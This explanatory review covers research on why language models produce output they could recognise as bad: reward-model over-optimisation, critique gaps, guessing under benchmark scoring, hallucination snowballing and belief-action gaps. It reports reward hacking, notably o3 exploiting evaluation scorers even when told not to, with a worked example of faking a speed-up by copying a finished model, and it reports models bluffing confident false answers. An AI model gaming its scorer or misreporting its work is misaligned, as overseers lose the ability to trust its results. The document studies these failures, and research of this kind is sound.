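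Millidge himself warns that a reward model can have weaknesses that training will find, particularly if the model being trained is much more powerful and nothing restrains the optimisation. That condition matters to the whole dispute because a judge can be right about nearly everything a model would ordinarily write and still fail as a target for training.

### Generated faces and the most face-like picture

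Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses generated faces to argue that models could learn human values closely enough. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile. If someone specified them and left out boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose isn't a normal face either, but image generators don't leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person trying to write down all human values might forget one of them, but a system that learns from many examples makes much smaller mistakes. She shows eight generated faces, without picking the best ones, and all of them look like ordinary people.

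Her critics reply that these pictures are samples. A generator produces a face typical of its training data, whereas an AI system that pursues a goal searches for the outcome with the highest score. The better comparison would be the picture that a face detector rates as most face-like, and searching for that picture tends to produce something grotesque.

The mathematics of adversarial networks supports the critics on this point, because a search over all possible pictures includes some whose scores training doesn't constrain.

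A simple calculation shows how much the search matters. Suppose a judge correctly scores all but one in a million of a model's possible outputs, and scores the rest far too high.

| How the system picks an output | Chance of picking the overrated kind |
|---|---|
| Takes one sample | 0.0001% |
| Takes the best-scoring of 1,000 samples | 0.1% |
| Takes the best-scoring of a million samples | 63% |
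| Searches for the highest possible score | 100% |

The judge's accuracy is 99.9999% in every row. An ordinary test of the judge would almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

Grace's defenders point out that nobody generates faces by maximising a detector's score. A face generator produces a normal face even when its random input is set to the most probable value, with every number at zero. Future systems might likewise sample plans from a learned distribution of good plans. The critics answer that sampling from typical human essays produces typical essays, and people want AI systems to write better ones. A system that does better than typical needs some way of preferring better outputs, so it still needs a judge.

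Both points seem right, so the answer depends largely on how hard the judge's score is optimised. Choosing the best of ten answers optimises it only a little, while long reinforcement learning optimises it much more. Qu and colleagues' self-correction for image generators also follows the gradient of a judge's score, but in small steps from an ordinary sample, and the pictures stayed coherent. The faces example is good evidence that models can learn complicated concepts from data, but much weaker evidence that a learned score will stay accurate when a powerful system maximises it.

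Faces are also a favourable case because people recognise them almost perfectly. People are much worse at judging whether a plan for a society would turn out well, so the training labels would contain errors that a model could learn along with the values.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

If people can't fully trust a model's verdicts, they could ask for its reasons and check those. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to summarise texts, predict whether a summary was flawed, and write critiques naming the flaws. The discrimination-critique gap is how much better a model is at detecting flaws than at stating them in a way that people can confirm.

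On the summaries, the models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. Both abilities improved with size, but the gap between them stayed about the same. There was also a gap on a kind of logic puzzle. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, the gap was negative. A critique of a wrong reading answer only had to give the right one, and the models did that better than they judged whether a critique was needed.

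Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model marks 80 of 100 flawed summaries as flawed but can explain the flaw in only 60. Human overseers can confirm those 60 flaws by checking the text. For the other 20, they have only the model's judgement, and if they reject every summary it marks, they also reject the good ones it marks by mistake. Nobody detects the 20 flawed summaries that the model doesn't mark.

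The gap could mean that the model knows about flaws it doesn't report, which would be worrying in a system that might deceive people. But there are other possible explanations. People often sense that something is wrong with a text before they can say what, and a detector trained on labelled examples may respond to patterns that don't correspond to any particular statement. Leike, who worked on the study, thought the gap was surprisingly small and reported that OpenAI had struggled to find a clear case of it in toy tasks or code. He still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink as models got larger.

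In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. So a model can improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it, and people who read the critique to understand the change could be misled.

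Imperfect critiques can still be useful. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people working alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique computer code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

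This is strong evidence that critiques help people evaluate code. It doesn't show that the gap has closed, because a count of the bugs a critic reports leaves out any it could detect but not explain. The bugs were also ordinary mistakes, including some that people inserted for the experiment, so they may be easier to explain than flaws that a capable system has tried to hide. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody yet knew how well the proposed ways of combining human and AI judgement would work, and argued for building prototypes to find out.

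## Why do models produce output they can recognise as bad?

Better judgment improves a model's output only if it affects what the model writes or does, and sometimes it doesn't. A model may give an answer, write code or take an action that it would reject if asked to judge the result. Such cases limit how much good discrimination can help align models with human intentions.

The remedy depends on the cause. A model that lacks a fact needs more data or a way to look it up, while one that has the fact but doesn't use it may only need to reason in a different order. If training rewards something other than what people want, extra knowledge may just make the model better at earning the reward.

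### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates shows that the model was far from certain of any of them, yet it answered every time.

The Is-It-Valid theorem explains why a base model makes errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive later training because of the way developers score models. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is never the best response, however small p is.

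Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100, and their guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 64, but gives 36 false answers. A developer who selects the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

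They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this target, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds. With that penalty, a model that was 70% confident would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, against the instructions. With a penalty of 3 it would lose 0.2.)

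| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a target of 0.75, the model that abstains still scores 60, and the one that guesses falls to 64 − 108 = −44.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, once used in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the confidence target, and that developers should include such targets in the benchmarks they already compete on, not only in special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another. A single model can do best at every stated target by adjusting how readily it answers. Researchers could check whether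 a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across targets.

The cause here is the objective, and the remedy is to change the scoring. But the argument only shows what maximises a score. It doesn't measure how much of the bluffing in real models comes from benchmarks, which developers don't necessarily train on. The remedy also relies on good discrimination, because a model that puts a 90% probability on a wrong date will still give that date at a confidence target of 0.75, and lose the 3 points.

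### Exploiting the scorer

A scoring program can reward worse things than guessing, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Suppose a model is asked to speed up a training script without changing the model that the script produces. A script that skipped the training and copied a finished model would be extremely fast, and a poorly designed scoring program might accept it.

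Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the scorer 30% of the time and an exploit passes 90% of the time. The model starts with equal shares of each, and every round of training reweights them by their average reward. The exploit's share then rises from 50% to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. The model might correctly identify the exploit as cheating at every stage, but that has no effect on training because the reward doesn't include the model's judgement.

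In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities, described unusually high rates of such behaviour on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. METR found that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a replication attempt that focused on a task like the one above, in which the model has to speed up a script.

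*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* covers five models in four scenarios, one adapted from RE-Bench and another from a chess test by Palisade Research. Again o3 hacked by far the most, often even when told not to, followed by o1-preview. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One weakness is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five models tested, also judged the results.

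The cases where models kept hacking despite an instruction not to are the most relevant to discrimination. The prompt stated what the user didn't want, so the models probably weren't ignorant of the user's wishes. More likely, they hacked because they had been rewarded for passing the scorer. Still, a model could know the rule and fail to notice that a particular shortcut breaks it. To rule this out, researchers would need to show the model the same conduct in a fresh session and ask whether it was what the user wanted.

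If the model answers correctly, teaching it more about people's intentions won't help much, and developers have to change the reward. They could penalise exploits that a monitor catches. In the example above, suppose the monitor catches 20% of exploits and never flags honest work. An exploit then earns an average reward of 0.72 − 0.2P, where P is the penalty, and honest work earns 0.30. Honest work earns more once P is above 2.1. If the monitor catches only 5% of exploits, P has to be above 11.1.

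The model's own judgements could serve as the monitor, so that its ability to recognise bad output would influence its behaviour. But training would then also favour exploits the monitor fails to detect, the same over-optimisation that affects learned reward models.

### Defending an early mistake

Sometimes a model contradicts its own knowledge without any reward for doing so. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a mistake and then invents false claims to support it.

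Their explanation is that the models often guess an answer and then justify it. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, but a language model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps in sequence. The first word then stays in the text that the model has to continue, and the most coherent way to continue after "No" is to give a reason why the answer is no.

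Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%. They then extracted the false claims from each model's explanations and asked that model about them in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%.

The accuracy figures partly reflect which word a model favoured, because the correct answer was "Yes" for every question about primes and "No" for all the others. The recognition rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Even so, the models' separate answers about particular factors are hard to reconcile with their explanations.

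Reasoning before answering helped a lot. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 did go wrong, about 95% of the time its reasoning still contained a snowballed claim. Raising the sampling temperature didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct one.

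Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something close to this suggestion. He first placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

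A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower on its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41%.

Models seem to fail to use knowledge they have, and Tsui traces this failure to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The typical example contains none in the usual datasets for instruction training, but 30 in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training. However, every item in Tsui's three main datasets contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait"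 would make a model abandon a right answer, which is what made revision harmful in the earlier self-correction experiments.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them, and may be unable to recognise the rest. So the blind spot is large for errors a model can detect, but removing it might fix only a small share of the errors models make.

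Reasoning models often write words like "Wait", but they too can continue a mistaken line of reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem together with reasoning about a different problem. Large models from the DeepSeek R1-Distill family could almost always tell whether the reasoning addressed the right question. But when the researchers inserted the same reasoning at the start of the models' own thinking, accuracy on the problems fell sharply. Across all the kinds of unhelpful reasoning tested, the largest drop was 92% of the original accuracy.

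For short irrelevant passages, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures. It carried on with the wrong problem in 28 of them. It stopped at least once to re-examine its work in 29, but checked only details within the line of reasoning it was already following. An instruction to look for mistakes barely changed accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped more, particularly after reasoning that contained errors, but accuracy in those cases reached only about half its normal level.

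The models had an advantage when recognising bad output in this experiment, because the researchers' question told them what to look for. When solving a problem, a model has to think to check whether it is solving the right one. The models were poor at recognising errors in reasoning that addressed the right problem, so making better use of their verdicts wouldn't have been enough.

More recent work suggests the problem remains. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) takes false steps from a reasoning trace and asks the model about each one as an independent question. It calls an error "context-sensitive" if the model has the knowledge but the surrounding reasoning causes it to make the error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, but it uses a stronger model to identify the errors, so it doesn't test whether the bigger models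 could have recognised them.

If the context is the problem, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) offers a remedy, which is to have the model review its work in a new session. The paper argues that the model will then treat the text as someone else's, which should avoid the blind spot, although it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session can't help with errors that the model can't recognise in any context.

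### Working out the right action and taking another

A model can also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning and then act against it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured reasoning and action separately. They gave Google's Gemma 2 27B 50 presses on a row of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as possible. The buttons had different average rewards, which the model could discover only by pressing them.

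A good strategy has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, does this by giving each button a score:

score = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus shrinks as the button is pressed more often. In the standard version, an untried button has an unlimited bonus, so UCB tries every button before it repeats any. Suppose red has averaged 0.5, green 0.3, and nobody has pressed blue. UCB presses blue, while a greedy player presses red, the best of the buttons already tried.

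Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to write out the algorithm, calculate a score for each button and then act on the scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score also had the highest true score, which happened 87% of the time. They report that when the reasoning was correct, Gemma made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the best choice only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, which would still mean that Gemma followed its own correct calculation in at most 36% of these cases.

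Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the right answer was already in the text. A simple program that pressed whichever button had the highest calculated score would have chosen correctly in 87% of the same situations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar remedy for a related failure, in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes carrying it out. It recommends running the algorithm in an ordinary interpreter instead.

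Schmied and colleagues tried to fix this by training smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons. After training, the models explored more and lost less reward. Giving them an extra point for trying each new button helped further, raising the share of buttons they tried from 50% to 70%. This supports the idea that rewards can bring behaviour closer to knowledge. But the researchers measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the better play is only indirect evidence that training closed the gap.

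*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. In three cases that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose to move that way. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the model reported and acted in separate runs.

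Okcu and colleagues also estimated the gap over 3,194 decisions. They read the model's beliefs about the maze with a trained probe, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

R = (expected value of the best action, given the beliefs) − (expected value of the action taken)

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, so the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned. But the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions at random. Some of the remaining gap may come from a poor estimate of what the model valued, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

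### Was the verdict available in time?

Most of these experiments ask the model to judge its output in a separate question, often after it has answered. Perhaps the model recognises the problem only because it is asked, and did not know about it while writing.

This objection is partly right about the prime numbers. When GPT-4 wrote "No", it hadn't yet proposed any factor. Knowing that 13 doesn't divide 9,677 would have helped little, because showing that 9,677 is prime by trial division means testing all 25 primes up to 97. GPT-4 got the first word wrong because it hadn't done that work. The separate verdict became relevant only a few words later, when GPT-4 proposed 13 as a factor. GPT-4 could avoid the original error by reasoning before it answers, and the false explanation by checking each claim.

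The objection doesn't apply to the button experiment, because Gemma calculated the scores earlier in the same text and so had them available when it acted.

The maze results are more mixed. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In half of the decisions, its preferred direction had stopped changing by about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically more than 500 tokens before. A model may therefore write much of its reasoning about a choice after making it. But the reasoning still affected the choice. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from another decision, the model's choice tended to follow the new text.

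Editing the activations had much less effect, which fits the earlier concern that a probe may pick up information the model doesn't use. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses this concern by comparing the payoff a model earned in games with the payoff it could have earned by acting on the beliefs a probe extracted. The difference is a real loss, whether or not the model used those beliefs in its decision. The paper found the same gap for beliefs that models stated in words, which need no probe. On this view, a model shows the gap if it has accurate information in an accessible form and doesn't use it.

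That reply persuasively explains what the model could have gained, but it doesn't establish why the model produced bad output. If the information never reached the part of the computation that chose the action, a better reward might teach the model to use it, or developers might have to supply it in the prompt. The timing matters most to overseers when an action has immediate effects. They can discard a bad answer if the model rejects it a minute later, but an agent may already have deleted a file by then.
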